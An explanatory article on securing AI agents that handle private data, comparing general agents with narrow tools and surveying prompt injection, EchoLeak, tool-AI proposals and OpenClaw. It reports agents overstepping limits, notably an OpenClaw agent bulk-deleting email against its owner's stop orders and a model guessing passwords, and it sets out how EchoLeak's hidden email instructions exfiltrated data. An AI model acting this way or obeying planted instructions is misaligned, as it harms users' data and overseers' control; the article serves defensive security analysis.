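# Can autonomous AI agents be trusted with sensitive data, or will narrow tools take their place?

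## Agents, narrow tools and why private data is hard to protect

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using software tools itself. An agent arranging a trip might search a mailbox for the dates, compare flights on several websites, pay with a stored card and enter the booking in a calendar. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to continue text. A separate program runs the model in a loop in which it picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action. A narrow tool is an AI system limited to one kind of task, with a fixed set of inputs and permitted actions, such as a program that reads invoices and fills in four fields of a ledger.

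Agents are generally more useful when they can read and do more. An assistant that finds dates in someone's email, for example, must be able to open the mailbox. The same access exposes sensitive data, which is information whose disclosure or loss would harm a person or organisation, such as messages, passwords, health records and account details. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research, describes clinical agents that read patient records, analytics agents that read payroll tables and personal assistants that read private correspondence. Security specialists and AI developers disagree about whether anyone can secure general agents well enough for such work, or whether narrow tools will do most of it.

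### Breadth, autonomy and authority

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, uses it for any system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. That covers both a mail summariser and a program that runs a company's servers. Much of the debate over agents and tools conflates three properties that can vary separately. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can handle. Autonomy is how much it does before a person reviews the work. Authority is what its owner permits it to read, change, send or spend.

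*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates several well-known systems on separate scales, and a system can rate high on one and low on another. A Waymo robotaxi does little besides drive, yet it has high autonomy and acts directly on the physical world. The original ChatGPT handled translation, advice and programming questions, but it waited for a person at each turn and could not take actions online. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, chose its own moves but affected nothing outside the game. The paper's "efficacy" scale measures a system's power to change its surroundings. Efficacy overlaps with authority but also includes skill, whereas authority covers only what the system is permitted to do, which its owner can set directly.

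A general model with read-only access to one folder has great breadth but little authority, while a trading program that only places orders may control millions of dollars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar contrast between an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades and one that executes them. Both do the same narrow job, but a mistake by the one that executes trades costs money before anyone has checked it.

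Developers can also narrow an assistant's permissions without making its model less general or capable. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security flaws, describes an assistant that summarises incoming mail through a plug-in that can also send it. An outsider's email could trick the assistant into forwarding private messages. The entry suggests using a plug-in that can only read mail, a login that grants only reading rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. The first two reduce the assistant's authority, and the third reduces its autonomy.

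In practice, the properties tend to grow together. Nobody can list in advance everything a general assistant will need, so owners grant it broad access. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, and that users see less of what happens to the data as autonomy increases. The older security rule of least privilege gives a program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. That rule is easy to apply to an invoice reader but much harder to apply to an assistant whose next task is unknown.

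### Why a model confuses data with orders

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from the data they operate on. For years many websites failed to do this, and attackers typed database commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection after the language of the commands. The fix was to send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

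Language models have no equivalent. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to process as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process separates instructions from content. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the model may comply.

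This is prompt injection, in which text planted in material a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into breaking its developer's rules. A jailbroken chatbot may embarrass the company that made it, whereas prompt injection can harm the person using the assistant.

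Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to give outside text less weight, marking that text so that it stands out, and running detectors over it. David C accepts that these methods help but describes them as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one, and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. David C argues that an LLM will always be open to this kind of trick, so designers should plan for attacks that succeed.

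Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", that confusion can lead to data theft when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with email access has all three, since the inbox holds secrets, strangers can write to it and the agent can reply. Removing any one of them stops an attacker from stealing data by this route. The trifecta covers only theft, though. To destroy files or trigger a payment, an attacker needs just the planted text and an agent with authority to delete or pay.

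### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and passes whatever looks relevant to the model with the question. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research arm, found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak this material. Ravia (2025) published Aim Labs' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the chain of failures in *EchoLeak*.

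The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee asked Copilot a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot's search put the email in the same prompt as the company's internal documents. Microsoft screened incoming material with a classifier, a model that judges whether text is safe, but the email looked like ordinary business correspondence and got through. The email instructed Copilot's model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and include it in a web address in its answer.

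Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data leaked through an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, as browsers do, and the address it requested contained the secret. Microsoft let images load only from places on an allow-list, but a Microsoft service on that list relayed the request to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no affected customers. Willison lists similar flaws in earlier systems, including ChatGPT (April 2023), Google Bard (November 2023) and Slack (August 2024), so Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks either needed the user to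 point the chatbot at a hostile document or could extract only limited kinds of data, whereas EchoLeak had neither limitation.

The case suggests that low autonomy or read-only access is not enough to protect private data. Copilot had broad access, but it answered questions one at a time and could not send messages itself, so a review of its permissions would have made it look low-risk. Data could leave through a feature of the screen that displayed the answer, which few people would count as one of the assistant's permissions.

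Agents can leak private information through many more channels than simple chatbots can. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a company could protect privacy in a simple chatbot at a single point, by filtering the final answer. An agent also writes database queries, passes text to tools, exchanges messages with other agents and saves notes to memory, and private information can escape through any of these. Notes from one session may appear in another, possibly to a different user. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records a case from September 2025 in which a researcher showed that a malicious PDF could make an agent in Notion, a workplace notes service, put a company's client data into a web search. The search itself sent the data to the attacker, regardless of what the agent then told its user.

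### Hijacked agents and agents that go wrong by themselves

EchoLeak required an attacker, but an agent can do comparable damage without one by misreading a request, deleting the wrong folder or taking a step its user never authorised. In a post of August 2026, Willison separates such accidental damage from prompt injection and says prompt injection worries him more. Developers have also begun to report on the two problems separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company's September model is more resistant to prompt injection and, as a distinct improvement, much less likely to act outside the boundaries it has been given. When Anthropic monitored internal use of the preceding model, Claude Opus 5, it caught an early version guessing passwords after an accidental logout, with no attacker involved.

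A detector for planted instructions won't catch an agent's own mistakes. Limiting the agent's permissions protects against both, because an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it.

Prompt injection ranks lower in public incident records than in the judgment of security specialists. OWASP, the non-profit behind the catalogue of flaws, put it first again in its list for 2026. But it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop these attacks. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals still found stolen passwords easier to use. Many of the best-documented leaks, including EchoLeak, are demonstrations by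 researchers.

Excessive agency, the risk that covers both hijacking and error, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

### Why 99% counts as a failure

Willison sets a strict standard for defences against prompt injection: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." An attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. A 99% success rate is excellent in most other settings, such as spam filtering, where missing one message in a hundred takes up a few seconds of the user's day.

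Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if only 0.1% of attacks succeed, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give the same chance. Attackers can easily make that many attempts by sending the same email to thousands of people, or by planting one text on a public web page and waiting for agents to read it. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

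The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, which is not quite true of real attacks. The table compares the formula with results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and with older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differ, so the rows do not show how much Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.5.

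| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding scenarios (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

The measured figures all fall below the prediction, by less than five percentage points at 10 and 15 attempts and by about 35 points at 100 and 200. This is probably because successes cluster in scenarios with a weakness that attackers find repeatedly, while other scenarios resist attack, so an average rate overstates the danger to a typical target. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise the figures relative to the prediction, because later attempts would be better than earlier ones.

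Even so, with an average of roughly one success in 180 attempts, the testers breached 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, and a company can't easily tell whether its own deployment resembles those 13. But the testers had advantages that most criminals lack. They tuned their attacks on the same scenarios used in the test and could fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. Extra detectors cut the number of breached scenarios from 13 to 4. Without those detectors, the previous model, Opus 4.8, was breached in 23 of the 40, so resistance is improving quickly.

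How much protection an agent needs depends on how much harm one successful attack could do, which in turn depends on what the agent is authorized to do. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for an agent that can see only a restaurant's opening hours, but not for one that can empty a bank account. Developers can lower *p* by training a more resistant model. They can also use ordinary software to limit the model, for example by blocking the ways data can leave, or give the system a smaller job so that a hijacked or mistaken model has access to less. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of protection and acknowledges that restricting what an agent may do can make it less useful.

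## The proposal to build tools instead of agents

One way to narrow an AI system's job is to have it advise people but never act for them. The idea predates language-model agents, and most people who debated it worried about loss of control, in which an AI system more capable than people pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it. They said little about stolen email or bank details. But a design that stops a system from acting on its own goals can also stop it from acting on an attacker's, so some of their arguments also apply to data security.

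### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected very capable AI to be an agent that maximises some measure of success, and was looking for one that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky's second objection, which a reader reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, the tool.

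Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, choose another route or ignore the advice. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and other good options, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software and replace "execute" with "summarise".

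He distinguished the tool from an "oracle", an AI that has goals but is confined to answering questions. An oracle might manipulate the people who consult it, whereas a tool might misread a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, answering for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, treated the proposal as a kind of oracle and renamed it "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

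Some critics pointed out that a system may need to gather information before it can score its options, and gathering information is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could work from the data it has, perhaps with a short list of safe look-ups, and recommend any further data collection to its users. Users could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen that those steps worked.

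For private data, the main benefit of Karnofsky's design is that a person decides whether to act on the tool's advice. A hostile email can distort a tool's recommendation, but the tool cannot send a message or make a payment. However, Karnofsky assumed that the data could be trusted and that displaying an answer was harmless. An email assistant's data includes whatever strangers have written to its user, and in the EchoLeak attack, Copilot leaked secrets while displaying its answer. A secure tool therefore also needs a display that cannot contact outside servers.

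Stuart Armstrong raised a different worry in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the most powerful resource available may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. One commenter replied that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. That seems right for tools that answer narrow questions. Developers later turned language models into agents without the models having to recommend it. They put the models in a loop and connected them to other software because users wanted tasks done.

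### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a fuller alternative. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that build new ones. He thought a single general agent that kept rewriting itself would add little, because the collection could already do whatever people wanted from such an agent.

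A system can know a great deal and still have a task that is "bounded" in Drexler's sense. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends once it has turned one text into another. Drexler also allowed for agents, as long as they were stable and focused on particular tasks.

Drexler's most useful point for data security is that builders can control what information each service receives, even if nobody understands how its neural network represents what it has learned. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have," he wrote, however the components encode their messages to each other. A scheduling service that receives only a patient's free hours cannot reveal the diagnosis, even if an attacker controls it completely. The protection is limited, though, because a system may be able to infer information it was never given,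 such as an illness from a list of prescriptions.

The services still have to be combined, so Drexler's collection includes some that coordinate the others and give the user a seamless interface. If a coordinating service reads everything the mail, calendar and banking services produce, an attacker who hijacks it can read it all too. Drexler also expected developers to improve services by pooling experience from many deployed copies, as makers of self-driving cars do. For email assistants, that would mean pooling users' correspondence.

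Drexler warned that services carry risks too. He said that they could help criminals, that several services working together might start to behave like an agent, and that there is no clear line between agents and other systems.

### Branwen's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. In Branwen's view, agents are faster because they do not wait for people, and more capable because they can choose what to compute, observe and learn.

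The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, the whole process can become at most 1/*h* times faster, however fast the machine gets. In Branwen's example, a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed. Similarly, if an assistant drafts an email in 5 seconds and the user spends 15 checking it, even an instant draft would make the process only a third faster. As models improve, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay.

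Branwen also doubts that the review helps much, because a summary may leave out the drawback that matters and people check less as they come to trust a tool. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, players at first improved on the programs' choices. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The arithmetic is correct, but it matters only where delay does harm. A trading firm can lose money in a fraction of a second, whereas a patient rarely suffers if a clinic receives a file an hour later. Drexler similarly expected people to hand over fast "tactical" decisions, such as those in missile defence and trading, and to keep slower decisions with higher stakes, for which an AI can simply suggest good options. Many decisions about private data are of the slower kind. Nobody wants to approve hundreds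 of small steps, but a user could approve only the few that are hard to reverse.

The chess comparison is also weaker for security. A chess player has nothing to add once the program finds better moves, but the owner of a bank account knows whether she asked for a payment and can refuse one she did not request, even if the model is better than she is at everything else. This works only if she reads the request, so Branwen's point about inattention still applies.

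The argument about capability starts with how neural networks process inputs and learn. They do better when they can concentrate on the relevant parts of an input and spend longer on hard problems. They also learn faster when they can pick their own examples. For example, a researcher who tests random temperatures would need on the order of a thousand tests to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the starting range. Choosing each temperature to halve the remaining range would take about ten. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in the human games.

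These are real advantages, but most of them don't require access to anyone's accounts. A model can direct its own attention, choose its training examples and play against itself without permission to send an email. A developer could train a model as an agent in a simulated office and then deploy it as a tool. Branwen's argument applies more directly to information a model needs while working. An assistant will answer better if it can search the web, but its search queries can leak private data, as the Notion case showed.

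Branwen also gives what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent should match or beat a tool, given enough experience to learn when acting helps. The agent can do anything the tool can, because it can always choose to only communicate. Mathematically, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets.

This assumes that the agent does the choosing. If an attacker can sometimes choose instead, extra options can make the system worse. Let *V* be the extra yearly benefit of an agent over a tool when nothing goes wrong, *L* the extra loss if an attacker takes control, and *p* the yearly probability of that happening. The agent is worth having only if

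(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

If the agent saves a firm an extra $2,000 a year and a hijacking would cost an extra $500,000, the firm should prefer the tool whenever *p* is above about 0.4%. The figures are invented, but they show why the same agent may be a good choice for booking restaurants and a bad one for payroll.

### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether tools and agents compete. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, compares intelligence with physical strength. Barak is much weaker than a champion who can carry 300 kilograms, but Barak with a forklift is stronger. The forklift supplies strength without having goals, and a language model could supply intelligence in the same way to a person or an AI agent.

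Barak's reason is that developers spend the vast majority of the computation for such models on training them to predict how text continues. They then use a small amount of further training, or a set of instructions, to turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. On this view, most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict from a fixed collection of data, and tools and agents are specialised versions of that predictor. Barak does not deny that people will build agents, and does not insist that a person approve every action.

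As a result, many agents with different owners could use the same model. Barak therefore thinks many competing agents are more likely than a single dominant one, though not necessarily safer. Sharing a model also creates a data security risk that Barak does not discuss. If thousands of assistants depend on one model, an attack that exploits a weakness in it may work on many of them.

Barak's account also leaves open how much authority each agent should get. A forklift has no goals, but it can still do damage if the wrong person operates it. Likewise, a language model without goals can follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

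### A limit on autonomy

Two proposals from 2025 revived the case against agents after companies had started selling them. The first, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), divides AI systems into five levels according to how much the model controls what the program does. Its authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
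|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Summarising a letter |
| Router | Which prepared path the program follows | Sending a complaint to billing or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Looking up a date in a calendar |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order and for how long | Arranging a trip |
| Fully autonomous agent | The above, plus new code that it writes and runs | Writing a program to reorganise a company's files |

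Mitchell and colleagues would permit the first four levels, in which people keep some control, and forbid the fifth. They reviewed research, product marketing and industry surveys, and considered how autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that more autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient but also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. They reasoned from other people's claims about agents and did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm.

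Unlike most of the older texts, the paper deals directly with data security. It warns that an attacker could hijack an agent to steal confidential information, and that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. According to the paper, developers control the code at the first four levels, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code, however, could leak data in a way nobody foresaw.

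The ban is poorly suited to protecting private data, though, because the levels measure autonomy, while the damage an attacker can do depends mostly on authority. Copilot only answered questions, so it was probably near the bottom of this scale, yet EchoLeak worked against it. A mail agent at the fourth level can have everything in Willison's lethal trifecta. But an agent that writes its own code on a sealed computer with no network connection cannot send anything out.

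In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so their proposal would permit a coding agent kept inside firm limits. Their table of levels omits that condition, and without it the proposal would forbid most coding agents.

### Scientist AI

The second proposal concerns what kind of model to build. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), lead author Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Cohen and colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can do little except state probabilities.

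It would have two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses them to estimate the probability that an answer *Y* to a question *X* is true. If *D* is the data and *T* stands for a theory, the estimate is

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Each theory has more weight the better it explains the data and the shorter its description. Ten extra bits of description divide a theory's initial weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for lasting goals to develop.

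Averaging over theories matters most when the system acts as a check on an agent. Suppose an agent wants to send a client list to an outside auditor, and the company's privacy policy is ambiguous. The Scientist AI gives 70% weight to a reading that allows this and 30% to one that forbids it. It therefore reports a 30% chance of a violation, and the software blocks the message if the company's limit is 1%. An ordinary model might settle on the more likely reading and approve the message. However, a low limit will also block much legitimate work.

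Bengio and colleagues would permit three main uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of agents, and helping develop more capable AI safely. They also accept narrow agents, such as self-driving cars or laboratory robots, if limits on their abilities make the risk small enough. They oppose building general agents with superhuman abilities before anyone knows how to make them safe.

The paper concedes that the most serious objection is that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, having other software carry out the answer, and feeding back the result. Developers made agents out of language models in much the same way. The paper proposes having another copy of the Scientist AI check the questions and answers, supported by security measures and law. It also says that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it supervises,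 and that checking may not guarantee safety if the agent hides its goals. So far researchers have tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular fields.

Two features of the design would suit work with sensitive data. First, a system that returns only a probability can leak very little of a document, although one that also explains its reasoning can leak more. Second, the design separates the fact that someone wrote a statement from whether the statement is true. The system would treat an email containing "the user has approved this transfer" as evidence that someone wrote those words, then estimate whether the approval was real. Language models fail to make a similar distinction when prompt injection succeeds.

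It is unknown whether the check would withstand attackers. An estimated 1% chance of harm may be accurate on average but wrong in the cases an attacker searches for. The check would also have to read the private material it was judging, so the company would have one more system to secure.

### The predictions and the agents of 2026

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, but the leading companies have put great effort into agents. A typical agent still has his separation of planning from execution, because the model proposes an action and ordinary software carries it out. An owner can therefore require approval before the software acts, or remove its ability to perform the action.

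Drexler was right that AI systems would be assembled from parts and that people would improve them through organised development. He underestimated the appeal of one general model for many kinds of work, and of a personal agent with wide access. His rule about information at boundaries does not depend on that forecast and applies to both a 2026 agent and a translation service.

The evidence on how to train agents supports both Branwen and Barak. Willison quotes an OpenAI insider who describes Codex, the company's software engineering agent, as a model combined with a "harness" of instructions and tools. That fits Barak's picture of a general model with something added to make it an agent. But the same insider says OpenAI trains Codex models with the harness in place, so they use tools and act in repeated cycles during training. The model learns from acting, as Branwen expected, and the training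 for agency is more than a light addition at the end.

Coding agents write and run new code, so they have also made the fifth level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale common, at least as the scale's table defines it. Bengio and colleagues' idea of a separate check has fared better, though in a simpler form. Developers already use classifiers to screen what agents read and do, and extra detectors reduced breaches in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. These detectors are much closer to Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan, which adapts existing language models, than to a full Scientist AI.

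Branwen's forecast that people would want agents has held up best, but Branwen also wrote that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of a hacked fleet of machines might slow or stop adoption in some fields. Hospitals and banks face all of these pressures, so the popularity of coding agents is weak evidence of how much authority they will give to AI.

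## OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to everything

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and online accounts. It is almost the opposite of Karnofsky's tool, since it carries out actions itself and by default runs commands without asking. Its owners decide how much access to give it, and many have given it a lot. Their experience shows what can happen when people accept a general agent's risks to get its benefits.

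### From hobby project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January he was calling it Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw because he had never much liked the sound of "Moltbot".

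Interest surged that same week, just after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post messages to each other. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Steinberger announced in mid-February that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also contacted him personally. A new non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, took over the project. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes how the volunteers who ran it had trouble keeping up with demand. According to The AI Corner, Steinberger later said that more than 18,000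 people had reported problems or proposed changes to the code in eight months.

Public interest peaked in March and had cooled substantially by the end of August, when the team released version 2.0 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*). That version added shared sessions for teams. In September the foundation announced a separate edition for companies, and in October it released another update to the main software.

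### How it works

OpenClaw runs a program called the gateway on the user's machine, which connects a language model to everything else. The user sends a request through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The gateway passes it to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, sends the result back to the model, and repeats until the task is done. The user can pick a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or others. Most of these models run on the provider's servers, so whatever the agent reads usually leaves the user's computer even though OpenClaw runs locally.

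*Agents Unleashed* describes the text files in which OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory. They hold facts about the user, rules for the agent's behaviour and notes on its tools, and both the user and the agent can edit them. Another file sets when the agent wakes up and checks its connected applications, so it can start work without a new request.

Users extend the agent with "skills", which are folders of instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular job. They can write their own, ask the agent to write one or download one from a public repository called ClawHub. All Things Open credits skills with turning curious users into daily ones.

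With all of this connected, OpenClaw has every element of Willison's lethal trifecta several times over.

| Part | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and messaging | Past correspondence | Messages from strangers | Replies and new messages |
| Browser | Accounts the user is logged in to | Web pages | Forms, searches and page requests |
| Files and memory | Documents and notes about the user | Downloaded documents | None by themselves |
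| Command line | Any file the user can open | Output from downloaded programs | Connections to outside servers |
| Downloaded skills | Whatever the agent can reach | Instructions written by strangers | Whatever the agent can use |

Removing one connection, such as email, gives little protection, because the agent can still read a hostile web page and send a file through the browser. Planted text that the agent saves in its notes could also influence it days later.

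OpenClaw's default settings favour convenience. According to its security documentation, the agent can run commands on its owner's computer without approval, and the sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach, is off unless the owner turns it on. The documentation describes the lack of an approval step as a deliberate choice for a trusted single user. However, the agent also acts on text written by people other than that user.

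### Control panels open to the internet

Some of the first problems had little to do with AI. Owners manage OpenClaw through a web page, and some had left that page open to anyone on the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences, found hundreds of these open pages with a quick search. An intruder could read months of private messages and the passwords and keys for every connected service. They could also message the owner's contacts in the owner's name, or change what the owner saw.

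A much larger figure comes from *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, by McKerchar, who heads security at the firm Sophos. It cites research suggesting that more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed on the internet. Many of these may still have required a password, so the figure doesn't show how many mailboxes were open or how many thefts occurred.

People have misconfigured databases and cameras in the same way for decades, and better defaults can largely prevent the mistake. It does more harm when an agent has broad access, though. O'Reilly's examples exposed nearly everything their owners did online, while an open control panel for an invoice reader would expose only invoices.

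### Malicious skills

In early February 2026 the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. This was an old trick that relied on deceiving the user, so the attacker did not have to confuse the model.

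Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, with 677 from a single account. That total is hard to reconcile with Koi's audit a few days earlier, and may include deleted or repeated uploads. But all the counts suggest that ClawHub, which let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish, was badly contaminated within weeks of becoming popular.

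Carelessly written skills were also a problem. The security firm Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found 283 that placed passwords or access keys in the text the model reads, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026). The skills' developers may have meant no harm, but a prompt injection can extract anything in that text.

According to Unit 42, OpenClaw did not separate a skill's authority from the agent's, so installing a bad skill could give its author control of everything the agent could do, through accounts where the user was already logged in. A weather skill needs a location, but it could also read the user's mailbox. Least privilege would require separate permissions for each skill.

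Steinberger responded to the February reports by letting users flag suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink, and the project began working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Scanners are good at recognising known malicious programs, but a skill written only in plain English is harder to classify, because an instruction to copy a file may be part of a backup or a theft. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers were still finding malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

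### Prompt injection

In a hypothetical attack that McKerchar describes, a stranger emails an account that OpenClaw manages and asks the agent to reply with the contents of the owner's password manager. In McKerchar's view, anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions. A strong model would probably refuse so blunt a request, but subtler attacks can work. EchoLeak needed only one email to succeed against Copilot, which had far less authority than a typical OpenClaw installation.

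OpenClaw's *Security* says that most chat channels now answer an unknown sender with a code and ignore the message until the owner approves that person. This protects the agent against strangers on messaging apps, but it does much less for email and web browsing, where the agent has to read text from strangers.

OpenClaw's documentation says that prompt injection "is not solved". It recommends having a separate agent with no dangerous tools summarise outside material for the main one. That should help, although a planted instruction might survive in the summary. The documentation also advises using the strongest available model, because weaker ones are easier to hijack. But stronger models cost more, so this protection gets expensive for an agent that runs all day.

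An agent that can control a whole computer is also useful to intruders, and OpenClaw was installed in a real attack that began with prompt injection against a different product. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI system to sort problem reports from the public. On 28 January an attacker filed a report with an instruction in its title, and the system followed it. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reported that thousands of computers then installed OpenClaw with full access and without their owners' consent.

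### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known OpenClaw accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the agent on her email in late February. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on. She wrote that she had to run to the computer it was using "like I was defusing a bomb".

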